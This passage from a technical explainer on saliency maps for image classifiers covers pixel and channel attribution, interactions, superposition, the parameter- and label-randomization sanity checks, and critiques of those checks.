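| Rule 1 | 0.5 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0 |
| Rule 2 | 0.5 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 |

Turning the second pixel black reduces the score to zero under rule 1 and halves it under rule 2. The map and the score are consistent with both results.

Other methods do slightly better, because their raw values distinguish the two rules. The plain gradient is (1, 1) for rule 1 and (0.25, 0.25) for rule 2. Covering either pixel with black lowers the score by 0.5 under rule 1 and by 0.25 under rule 2. On a heatmap, rescaling removes this difference, so both rules produce two equally bright pixels.

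Redundant pixels cause the opposite problem. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) gives the example of a bicycle, which is still recognisable with any one pixel missing but not with a whole wheel missing. Suppose a wheel consists of 100 white pixels and the score is their sum divided by 50, capped at 1. Blacking out any one pixel leaves the score at 1, so covering one pixel at a time would suggest that none of them matters, even though blacking out all 100 reduces the score to 0.

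### Which patches are enough

Real classifiers seem to differ in much the same way as the two rules. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) divided each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and blurred all but a few. They searched for minimal sufficient sets of patches, which keep the class probability at 90% or more of its original value but no longer do so if any patch is removed. They then took patches away from each set and counted the partial sets that still kept the probability at 50% or more of its original value.

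| Network | Minimal sets per image | Patches per set | Partial sets keeping at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

VGG-19 and ResNet-50 are older convolutional networks, and ConvNeXt-T is a newer one that uses design ideas from transformers. Swin-T and DeiT-S are vision transformers, and the distilled version of DeiT-S was trained partly to imitate a convolutional network. In the older networks, removing a few patches from a minimal set usually destroys confidence, as under rule 1. ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T lose confidence more gradually, as under rule 2.

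A few images with large sets could dominate an average in the last column, because the number of possible partial sets grows exponentially with the size of the set. A set of 6 patches has 62, and a set of 12 has 4,094. But this can't explain the result for ConvNeXt-T, whose sets are smaller than those of VGG-19. Jiang and colleagues also trained two versions of a modified ConvNeXt-T that differed only in how they rescale values between layers. Changing from layer normalisation to batch normalisation cut the number of partial sets from 3,090 to 673, while the average set stayed at about 6.5 patches. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few channels dominate because it rescales each channel separately.

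Multiple minimal sets also make saliency maps ambiguous. If patches A and B are enough for the classification, and so are C and D, a map may highlight all four, just as it would for a network that needs all four at once. The search found an average of roughly 7 to 13 minimal sets per photograph, depending on the network, and may have missed some because it kept only the five best candidates at each step.

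### Pixels as units

Olah and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, doubt that an explanation should be about individual pixels at all. They make three complaints:

- A pixel's meaning is entangled with that of other pixels. For example, the same mid-grey can be white fur in shadow or black fur in sunlight.
- Simple changes in brightness or contrast alter the pixel's value without altering what the picture shows.
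- Pixels are far removed from high-level concepts such as the class.

The two-pixel contrast detector illustrates the second complaint. Brightening both pixels of image A by 0.1 gives (1.0, 0.2) and leaves the score at 0.8, but gradient times input changes from (0.9, −0.1) to (1.0, −0.2).

Olah and colleagues prefer to ask whether something the network detected at a position, such as a floppy ear, contributed to the classification "Labrador retriever". A saliency map cannot show this because it adds up all the channels at each position. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels on a 14 by 14 grid, so the map reduces about 100,000 activations to 196 numbers. If an ear channel contributes 3 and a fur channel 1, the map shows 4, as it would if the contributions were swapped.

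Adding up the positions instead gives each channel's contribution but doesn't show where in the image it came from. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that both summaries lose a lot, but keeping everything would leave tens of thousands of numbers to inspect. They compromise by grouping channels and positions that are active together. These groups are specific to one image and have to be recomputed for the next.

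### How many channels encode a concept

If every concept had its own channel, listing the channels would be a good explanation. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tested this idea, mainly on AlexNet. They used a collection of more than 60,000 images with labels for objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. For 682 concepts, the labels included an outline, and Fong and Vedaldi compared two ways of reproducing it:

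- The single-filter method marks the places where one filter's response is among its strongest 0.5%. For each concept, they chose the filter that worked best on the training images.
- The combined method does the same for every filter in the layer, then adds up the results with weights learned for that concept.

On new images, the combined method did at least as well for 91.6% of concepts in the first layer and 75.7% in the last convolutional layer. For deciding only whether the concept appeared in the image, the figure for the last convolutional layer was 88.1%. The exceptions were mostly concepts with few training examples or very small objects, where the learned weights are unreliable. In the last convolutional layer, outlines were best with about 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

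Individual filters also responded to several concepts. One filter in a late layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In the first layer, about 15% of filters were the best single filter for at least 20 concepts, though the layer has so few filters that the average was 10.7 concepts per filter.

These results show that a concept is usually easier to detect from several channels than from one. They don't show that AlexNet combines channels in the same way, because Fong and Vedaldi themselves trained the weights used to combine them. Researchers have to disable a channel to find out whether a classifier depends on it.

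### Removing one channel at a time

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, set individual channels to zero and measured how much worse the network became. They compared the damage with the channel's class selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the channel's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average for all other classes. A channel that averages 8 on cats and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.6.

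Three image classifiers did not seem to rely mainly on their selective channels, because removing those channels did not tend to do the most damage. In a network for MNIST digits, which has single units instead of channels, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective channels tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective channels were also no more important than others.

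*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), a reply to earlier work, also finds that removing one unit barely affects overall accuracy, but that accuracy on some classes drops significantly.

If a network with 1,000 classes loses 20 percentage points of accuracy on five of them, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 points. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units matter for most classes, some for a few and some for none. A few channels may therefore matter a great deal for a given class.

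Removing a channel can also do little damage because other channels carry the same information. People call this redundancy "distributed", but they use the same word for a pattern that no single channel carries. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) notes that the term has several meanings in neuroscience and deep learning. Removing one channel at a time cannot distinguish redundancy from a shared pattern.

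### Channels that cancel

Channels can also work against each other. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) produces a picture for each late channel by sending that channel's activations back to the pixels, with small learned corrections along the way. These pictures tend to show the whole scene, including the background. A single shared component accounted for, on average, 77.4% of their energy (the sum of squared pixel values) on bird photographs with one network and 95.9% on pet photographs with another.

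Shu then added up the pictures using the classifier's weights for the predicted class. The channels with positive weights gave a picture of both animal and background, and so did those with negative weights, but the total was concentrated on the animal. If the picture for channel $i$ is $V_i = C_i B + \delta_i$, where $B$ is the shared scene and $\delta_i$ is what is particular to the channel, the total is

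$$\sum_i w_i V_i = B \sum_i w_i C_i + \sum_i w_i \delta_i$$

The shared scene disappears when the first sum on the right is close to zero. For example, one channel might have a weight of +1 and values of 5 on the grass and 7 on the cat, while another has a weight of −1 and values of 5 on the grass and 4 on the cat. The weighted total is 0 on the grass and 3 on the cat. A heatmap of this total would suggest that the network ignores the grass, but both channels respond strongly to it and their contributions cancel out. A change to either response alone would change the score.

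The pictures are weaker evidence than they look because Shu trained the corrections to make the channel pictures add up to the original photograph, which may itself put some of the scene into each picture. Experiments that remove channels avoid this problem. Shu ranked channels by how strongly their pictures concentrated on the tail of one Birman cat, then removed 70% of the channels and tested the network on other photographs of the breed. The probability of "Birman" was 0.61 when the most tail-focused channels were removed first, 0.83 when the order was random, and 0.88 when they were removed last.

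In another test, Shu discarded 90% of a network's final channels and trained a new linear classifier on the rest. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, fell only from 88.2% to 87.5%, which suggests that the channels overlap a great deal. In a vision transformer, the total was not more concentrated on the animal, so the cancellation may not occur in every kind of network.

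### A gradient is also a pattern

One objection to step 3 is that a gradient already describes a pattern over all the pixels. The nine weights of the vertical edge filter from earlier together fully describe an edge that is darker on the left. Displaying their absolute values removes the signs, so the columns of −1, 0 and +1 become 1, 0 and 1, which would fit a detector for two bright stripes equally well.

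The gradient as a whole also explains why faint changes can have large effects. Suppose each of the 150,528 numbers in an image has a gradient of size 0.001. Changing one of them by 0.01 moves the score by 0.00001, but changing them all by 0.01, each in the direction that raises the score, raises it by about 1.5. No pixel has much effect individually, so none stands out in the heatmap.

Even the whole gradient leaves something out, as Srinivas and Fleuret point out. A linear model with $D$ inputs has $D + 1$ parameters, the weights and a constant, and a map has room for only $D$ numbers. On the white image, rule 1 has the same gradient as the plain sum $x_1 + x_2$, but the scores are 0.5 and 2. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that, in general, no saliency map can both stay the same wherever the network's linear formula does and account for the score. They therefore add a term for the biases $b$:

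$$S(x) = \nabla_x S \cdot x + \nabla_b S \cdot b$$

For rule 1 on the white image, this is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. In a deep network, the second term has a separate entry for each unit, so it also shows which channels contributed. Merging the entries into one heatmap, as FullGrad does, discards that information. As with a gradient map, the result for one image applies only to images with the same activation pattern.

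### Measuring interactions

Another response is to measure how pixels work together. For two pixels, the simplest way is to compare four scores:

$$S(1,1) - S(1,0) - S(0,1) + S(0,0)$$

This is 0.5 for rule 1 and 0 for rule 2, so it separates them immediately.

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, extend integrated gradients to pairs of inputs by applying the method to its own output. The first application gives the importance of input $i$, and the second shows how much input $j$ contributed to that importance. For two different inputs, the result is

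$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}\bigl(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\bigr)\, d\alpha\, d\beta$$

The second derivative measures how the slope for one input changes as the other input changes. In a ReLU network it is zero almost everywhere, because the network is linear within each region. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, without retraining the network.

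As the curve approaches a ReLU, the interaction under rule 1 on the white image approaches 0.375 × ln(4/3), or about 0.11. Under rule 2 it is 0. This method also distinguishes the rules, but gives a much smaller value than the comparison of four scores. The size of an interaction depends on how it is defined, as does the division of credit between single pixels.

Janizek and colleagues also consider a network that responds when exactly one of two inputs is on. Integrated gradients gives the same attributions whether both inputs are off or both are on, since the output is 0 either way. Their method reveals a negative interaction when both are on, because each input cancels the other's effect.

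The main obstacle is the number of pairs. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 11 billion pairs of colour values, but the speed tests in *Explaining Explanations* stopped at 500 inputs. Dividing the image into 49 patches leaves a manageable 1,176 pairs, but recognising a wheel or a face may depend on many patches at once. The 49 patches can be combined into about 560 trillion different sets, so Jiang and colleagues had to search for sufficient sets instead of testing every one.

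### Single units are not automatically better

Channels can be just as hard to interpret as pixels, so explaining a score by channels instead may not help. Leavitt and Morcos warn against assuming that a picture of what activates a unit represents its usual behaviour, or that the unit is responsible for a distinct part of the task. In separate experiments, they trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. Performance largely held up without selective units, and some networks performed better. This is stronger evidence than removing units after training would provide, because a network can learn another solution during training.

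Many units also respond to things that seem unrelated. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites examples that Dreyer and colleagues found near the end of a ResNet-50. One unit responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. A common explanation is superposition, which *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes as features overlapping because the network represents more features than it has units. According to Barez and colleagues, early work looked for units with a single meaning, but later studies found that units often respond strongly to several concepts.

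Combinations of units may be easier to interpret than single units. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared 100 random units with 100 features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features. The paper generated four images for each unit and feature, and a language model rated how clearly the four shared a concept. The images for a single unit often showed different textures or fragments of objects. The study was a small pilot, and a clear shared concept doesn't prove that the classifier uses that concept.

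Leavitt and Morcos propose a test of whether a network relies more on single units or on a combination of units. Researchers would first remove single units that respond to curves and measure how much accuracy on round objects falls. They would then do the same with a combination of units that represents curves. If the network relies mainly on the combination, removing it should reduce accuracy more than removing any of the single units.

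## Replacing the weights or the labels at random: the sanity checks

A network's weights store everything it has learned. Replacing them with random numbers leaves the network unable to classify anything, so a saliency map that stays the same afterwards cannot have been explaining what the network learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea, called sanity checks, and several popular methods did badly on them. The first test replaces the weights, and the second retrains the network on shuffled labels.

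Every explanation method gives the same output after certain changes, and it is useless for any task that depends on detecting one of them. Debugging a network requires a map that depends on the weights, because the fault may be there. A method that displayed the original photograph would fail this requirement, while the gradient of a linear classifier meets it because the gradient is the list of weights.

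### The parameter randomization test

The main version of the test, cascading randomization, destroys the network from the top down:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Do the same with the next layer down, leaving the layers above it random, and continue until the whole network is random.
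4. Compare each of the new maps with the original.

For photographs, Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a large classifier trained on ImageNet. They randomised it in 17 blocks, from the class scores down to the first convolution, replacing the filter weights, biases and batch normalisation values in each block. They also tested two smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on MNIST digits and on Fashion MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing. Before randomisation, the convolutional network classified 99.2% of the MNIST test images correctly and the fully connected network 98.7%. The random weights came from a normal distribution with its tails cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

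The first step randomizes the top layer and leaves all the lower filters intact. The class scores become arbitrary mixtures of what the layer below detects, so the network's predictions should be no better than guesses. A map that stays the same after this step may reflect what the lower filters respond to, but it cannot explain why the network scored one class above another.

In a second version, Adebayo and colleagues randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained. This shows which layers a map depends on, whereas the cascade combines the effects of all the layers randomised so far.

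They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways:

- rank correlation after taking absolute values, which ignores whether a pixel counts for or against the class
- rank correlation with the signs left in
- SSIM, which compares the maps patch by patch
- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each small area.

The last two measures are designed for natural images, so the study used them only for ImageNet. To see what a low value looks like, it compared maps for 50 ImageNet photographs with pure noise. For the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, all four measures were within 0.005 of zero. A clearly positive value therefore indicates a real resemblance, but the study sets no threshold above which a method fails.

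### Which maps changed

Plain gradient maps changed when the weights did. Grad-CAM maps changed too, and Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing.

However, whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the similarity measure. It would fail if judged by SSIM alone, because its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation, near the top of the range. Its SSIM scores may be high because Grad-CAM enlarges a small grid into smooth patches, so two maps can match over large blank areas even if their bright spots are in different places.

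Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which contains it as a factor. The published paper reports no change in either "regardless of model degradation", for every network and dataset. Adebayo and colleagues later corrected the claim about guided backpropagation on the page that hosts their code. The method is insensitive only to the weights of the higher layers, and randomising the lower layers does distort the map. Even when the whole network is random, the map still looks very much like the input image, as expected, since Nie and colleagues proved that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image.

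The corrected result is still damaging, because the higher layers turn general features into a decision between classes. Sixt and colleagues confirmed it when they randomised only the last layer and found that guided backpropagation maps stayed identical. Of the other modified backward rules they tested, again only DeepLIFT passed. For some rules, randomising the last layer occasionally reversed the sign of the whole map and changed little else. To avoid counting this reversal as sensitivity to the weights, Sixt and colleagues compared the original map with both the new map and its negative, and kept the higher similarity.

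In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) repeated the cascade on VGG-16 and treated it as a realistic bug, in which a programming error resets some weights before the network is used. The maps from guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and several relevance rules again barely changed when the higher layers were reset. A developer who checked only these maps could easily miss that those layers had been reset.

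Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still recognisable after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised. Rank correlation of absolute values, SSIM and the HOG measure all reflected this resemblance to the original maps. But the rank correlation of signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, so the maps' values had changed thoroughly even though the bird was still visible.

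The researchers also changed their view of the plain gradient during the work. An earlier paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), averaged rank correlations over 200 images per dataset. It concluded that random and trained networks produce similar explanations, and reported "remarkable consistency" for both gradients and integrated gradients after an initial decline. In the later paper, which replaced it and responded to objections by Sundararajan and Taly, the plain gradient passes the checks. The same kind of experiment can evidently lead to quite different conclusions, depending on how one compares the maps.

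### Why the outline survives

The result is mixed because both methods multiply a gradient by the image. Gradient times input is $x \odot g$, where $g$ is the gradient, and integrated gradients with a black baseline replaces $g$ with an average gradient. Randomising the network changes the gradients but leaves $x$ unchanged.

Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are black, with a value of 0, and the rest are white, with a value of 1, roughly as in an MNIST digit. If we multiply the image by two sets of random gradients, $u$ and $v$, the black pixels are zero in both resulting maps. Every white pixel therefore ranks above every black one by absolute value, and the rank correlation between the maps is about 0.98, even though $u$ and $v$ are unrelated.

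If we keep the signs, about half the white pixels rank above the black ones and half below. A white pixel's position in one map is unrelated to its position in the other, so the correlation is about 0. The same difference between the two measures therefore appears without any neural network.

Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar experiment on ImageNet photographs, which are less extreme than black and white digits. They multiplied each photograph by two random vectors and compared the products. The image still dominated both products, even when the random vectors changed drastically. They concluded that methods of this type could mostly be returning the image whenever the gradient looks noisy, as it usually does.

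Integrated gradients does depend on the weights, as the change in the signs proves, and showing positive and negative values in different colours makes some of that change visible. But a map usually persuades viewers because they recognise a shape in it, and in these maps the shape can come from the photograph alone.

### Training on shuffled labels

The label randomization test checks whether a map depends on the relationship between images and their labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so one picture of a 3 might be labelled 8 and another 1. They then trained a network until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the training images. Because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the pictures, the network can only reach this accuracy by memorising. On new images it does no better than guessing, which is about 10% accuracy for ten digits.

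"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also tests a network trained on randomly shuffled labels. It compares this network's maps with those of a network of the same design trained on the true labels, using the same test images for both. The paper gives the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanation of a scan stayed the same after training on those diagnoses, it could not have been explaining how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

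Unlike the first test, which randomizes a network's weights, this one compares two trained networks. Both fit their training data, but only the one trained on the correct labels has learned anything that applies to new images.

For MNIST and Fashion MNIST, the results were as follows:

- Plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially.
- Grad-CAM maps changed as well and became more disconnected.
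- Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly, unlike in the first test. On a handwritten 0, however, the map from the network with shuffled labels still gave positive importance to most of the digit.
- Integrated gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in their signs. The digit remained easy to recognise, particularly on MNIST, where the background is zero.

Guided backpropagation probably gives a different result here because of the lower layers. Retraining changes every layer, while the early steps of the cascade change only the top layers, to which the method is insensitive. Adebayo and colleagues do not count the visible change as a success, because the new map would still look plausible to someone without the original for comparison. They make the same point about integrated gradients and gradient times input, whose maps from a network that had memorised its labels could pass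 for legitimate explanations.

### How one random filter finds edges

Multiplying by the image cannot explain why some gradient maps also show outlines. Adebayo and colleagues therefore analysed a very small network, which applies one 3 by 3 filter to a grey image, passes the responses through a ReLU and adds them all up:

$$S(x) = \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{ReLU}(z_{ij}), \qquad z_{ij} = \sum_{k,l \in \{-1,0,1\}} w_{kl}\, x_{i+k,\,j+l}$$

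Here $z_{ij}$ is the filter's response when it is centred on pixel $(i, j)$, and $w_{kl}$ are its nine weights. To find the gradient for one pixel, note that the filter covers this pixel in nine different positions. In the position centred on $(i-k, j-l)$, the pixel lies under the weight $w_{kl}$. Raising the pixel's value slightly therefore changes that response at the rate $w_{kl}$, and the change reaches the score only if the ReLU there is on. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the ReLU at $(i, j)$ is on and 0 if it is off. Adding up the nine positions gives

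$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k,l \in \{-1,0,1\}} w_{kl}\, a_{i-k,\,j-l}$$

The paper has plus signs in the indices because it flips the filter first, which makes no difference to the argument.

The pixel's brightness does not appear in this formula, so with the weights fixed, the gradient depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are on. In an evenly coloured area that isn't completely black, the filter's response is the brightness multiplied by the sum of the weights, so its sign doesn't depend on how bright the area is. All such areas therefore have the same activation pattern and the same gradient. Near an edge, some responses can change sign, which changes the gradient.

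A single row of pixels is enough to see this. Take a filter with the weights (−2, 0, 1) and a row that goes from dark to bright between the third and fourth pixels, with more of the same on either side:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Response | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
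| ReLU | off | off | on | on | off | off |
| Gradient | 0 | −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient with the weights (2, 0, −1) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The gradient is 0 in both flat areas, although one is four times as bright as the other, and nonzero at the four pixels around the edge. In the last row, which uses different weights, every value changes, but the same four pixels stand out from a constant background. Neither case involves training.

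A filter whose three weights are all positive doesn't reveal the edge, because every ReLU is on and the gradient is the same everywhere. But random filters usually have weights of both signs. In pictures from the one-layer network, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all acted somewhat like edge detectors.

This seems to conflict with the result for Inception v3, where plain gradient maps did change when the weights became random. The results probably differ because of how the filters combine. The small network has one filter and adds up its responses. In a large random network, the outlines drawn by the many filters tend to cancel out, unless guided backpropagation removes the negative signals. Adebayo and colleagues say only that a similar principle may "perhaps" apply to stacked layers, and the formula above doesn't show that it does.

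### Comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness, using no training data and no classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps from Inception v3 for photographs of a junco, an ear of corn and a wheaten terrier. Several of the maps closely resembled the edge detector's output. The most similar were those from guided backpropagation and its variants, which were also the least sensitive to randomization.

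They also removed everything but the edges from a photograph and recomputed the maps. The new guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much like the originals.

The comparison shows that a convincing saliency map is poor evidence of how the classifier reached its decision. The outline of a terrier will fall on the parts of the photograph that a person considers relevant to "terrier", whatever method produced it. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, since viewers who already know what is in the picture can easily read a reason for the classification into its edges. The resemblance does not prove that guided backpropagation is an edge detector, since it also removes some of the background.

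A map that ignores the weights may still contain information about the network's architecture, which can be useful even before training. In the earlier 2018 paper, the researchers cite Alain and Bengio's finding that a simple classifier could read MNIST digits with a 2% error from the features of a small convolutional network with random weights, and they suggest that many maps mainly reflect such low-level features. Such a map is an adequate explanation only if knowing the architecture is enough for the task, which is rarely true when someone wants to know why a trained classifier answered "cat".

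### What a pass is worth

A saliency map must depend on the weights to explain what a network has learned, but that dependence is not enough. A program could use the weights to seed a random number generator and display the resulting noise. New weights would produce completely different noise, so the program would pass both tests with the lowest possible similarity, even though its maps would explain nothing about what the network had learned.

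Real saliency methods can also react to differences in the weights that do not matter. Woerl (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, examined how much maps vary with the randomness of training and found that even SmoothGrad maps can suffer from this variation. If two networks classify equally well and differ only in their random starting weights, a large difference between their maps is not a strength of the method. The randomization tests cannot detect this problem because they measure only whether maps change.

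Passing these tests implies even less about other photographs. The gradient of the two-pixel contrast detector depends entirely on its weights, yet it reverses from image A to image B. The tests compare two networks on the same image, so they don't check whether one network's map carries over to another image.

Adebayo and colleagues describe their work as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Later papers also dispute what it means when a method fails these checks. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* (2022) argues that strongly activated regions are likely to keep contributing to the output after the top layers are randomized. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) revisit the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

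### Making the classes compete for pixels

Once the tests existed, researchers could design methods to pass them. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, started from gradient times input and computed a map for every class instead of just one. When the input was a handwritten 3, the 3 was also clearly visible in the maps for other digits, including 5 and 7. Pixels highlighted for every class do little to explain why the network chose one class over the others, and they are also the most likely to stay highlighted after randomization.

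Their method, competitive gradient times input, keeps a pixel only if the chosen class "wins" it. A positive value must be higher than the pixel's value for every other class, and a negative value must be lower. All other pixels become zero. Suppose the chosen class is "cat", and the alternatives are "dog" and "automobile":

| Pixel | Cat | Dog | Automobile | Value in the final map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
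| On the ear | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| On the outline | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| On the collar | −2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |

The outline supports "cat", but it supports "dog" more strongly, so it drops out.

Comparing values across classes makes sense only if they are on the same scale. Gupta and Arora rely on completeness for this. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the image by $\lambda$ multiplies the score by $\lambda$, so $S(\lambda x) = \lambda S(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\lambda$ and setting $\lambda = 1$ gives

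$$x \cdot \nabla S(x) = S(x)$$

The pixel values for each class therefore add up to that class's score. This does not hold for networks with biases, but in VGG-19 the sum still rose roughly in proportion to the score for the image examined.

The method's maps change greatly under randomization because a random network gives no class an advantage. Gupta and Arora argue that each of the $k$ classes is equally likely to give a pixel its highest value, so the method removes the pixel from the chosen class's map with probability $1 - 1/k$. This slightly understates the share kept, because the method also keeps a negative value if it is the lowest among the classes. If the values are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the method keeps about $2/k$ of them. That is 0.2% for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, or some 300 of the 150,528 numbers in a typical image, but 20% for the ten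 classes in digit recognition.

The experiments agreed with this. On a photograph of a bird, the competitive map from VGG-19 went almost blank when only the last layer was randomized, whereas gradient times input still showed the bird after several more blocks were randomized. Adding the same competition to layer-wise relevance propagation removed much, but not all, of the bird's outline. The label test used a version of AlexNet trained on shuffled MNIST labels to more than 98% accuracy. The shape of a 3 was still visible with gradient times input but disappeared when competition was added. Gupta and Arora present these results as pictures, without similarity scores.

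A method that blanked out every map would also pass the sanity checks, so they had to explain why competition doesn't blank out the maps of a trained network too. They argue that the chosen class usually has a much higher score than the others, perhaps two or four times as high, so by completeness its pixel values must add up to more. They also expect each class to depend mainly on a small share of the pixels. If two classes each concentrate on 20% of the pixels, independently, they compete for only 4%.

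This argument and the simulations cover only one rival. On ImageNet, a pixel has to beat 999 rivals, and even a small chance of losing to each could add up to a large chance of losing to at least one. The better evidence is that the finished ImageNet maps looked about as good as those of gradient times input, but this was judged by eye, and the sanity checks had called such judgements into question.

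Competition is useful because a map that takes the alternatives into account comes closer to explaining why the network chose "cat" over "dog". But competition empties a random network's map without checking whether the original pixel values were right, so a method can pass the test without improving the attributions it started from. Gupta and Arora themselves call for subtler checks that disrupt the network less.

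Other papers that introduced new methods also reported randomization results. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the cascade on 1,000 images, used SSIM to compare the maps, and found that they changed as the weights were randomized. In *CAMERAS*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) treated the test as a constraint on the design. They wanted sharper maps than Grad-CAM's, and the obvious source of fine detail is the network's earlier layers. Those layers hardly distinguish between classes, so using them to gain resolution can make a method fail the sanity checks.

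## What the sanity checks do and do not show

Some researchers designed saliency methods to pass the randomization tests, while others questioned the tests themselves. These critics accept that a map should change when the network does, but they doubt that a bad score proves a method insensitive or that a better score means a better map. Some had a stake in the answer, because Sundararajan and Taly had helped invent integrated gradients, and most of the people who wrote the most detailed critique had helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). But their arguments rest on calculations and experiments that others can check, and most of the arguments are sound.

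### Absolute values and black pixels

Sundararajan and Taly answered the first of the 2018 papers, which had reported that integrated gradients hardly change when the network is given new weights. They traced this result on MNIST digits to two choices by Adebayo and colleagues, who had dropped the signs of the attributions and counted the black pixels. When the baseline is black, those pixels get an attribution of zero from any network.

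The shared zeros alone can produce a high rank correlation. Sundararajan and Taly found that two lists of positive random numbers had a correlation above 0.8 when the same half of the entries was zero in both. The proportion of zeros is higher in a typical digit image, where nearly 80% of the pixels are black.

They then left out the black pixels and repeated the test on 50 digits. The correlation between the maps' absolute values dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was randomised, and levelled off at about 0.4. For comparison, they multiplied digits by pairs of unrelated random vectors, and the resulting pairs had an average correlation of 0.424. The maps from the trained and randomised networks were therefore no more correlated than maps made from random gradients would be.

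The remaining 0.4 comes from pixel brightness. Pixels at the edge of a pen stroke are grey, and integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its brightness. Suppose one pixel has a brightness of 1 and another 0.1, and their gradients are independent draws from the same bell curve. The faint pixel then gets the larger absolute attribution only about 6% of the time, whatever the network has learned. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation fell to 0 even with the black pixels included.

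In new maps that showed positive and negative attributions separately, parts of a handwritten 8 switched from positive to negative as more layers became random. The trained network's map highlighted whole strokes, while the randomised networks' maps looked disjointed.

This doesn't justify heatmaps of absolute values, which keep the shape of the digit. Sundararajan and Taly don't claim that it does. They say they have not shown the method to be trustworthy and that visualisation needs more work.

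Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much of the similarity comes from multiplying by the image. They computed integrated gradients for an Inception network with and without this multiplication. Without it, the SSIM between the original and randomised maps was about half as high, and the maps looked random by the third step of the cascade. They advise people to compare the two versions of their own maps. This is sensible and takes little work, but the version without the multiplication is no longer complete, so it works better as a check than as a replacement.

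### One object in the middle of the picture

The digit is the only thing to highlight in an MNIST image. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that the maps for a trained network and a random one may therefore both highlight the digit, and that both maps may be correct. If so, their similarity is not evidence against the saliency method. Yona and Greenfeld suspect the same happens with ImageNet photographs, many of which show a single centred object.

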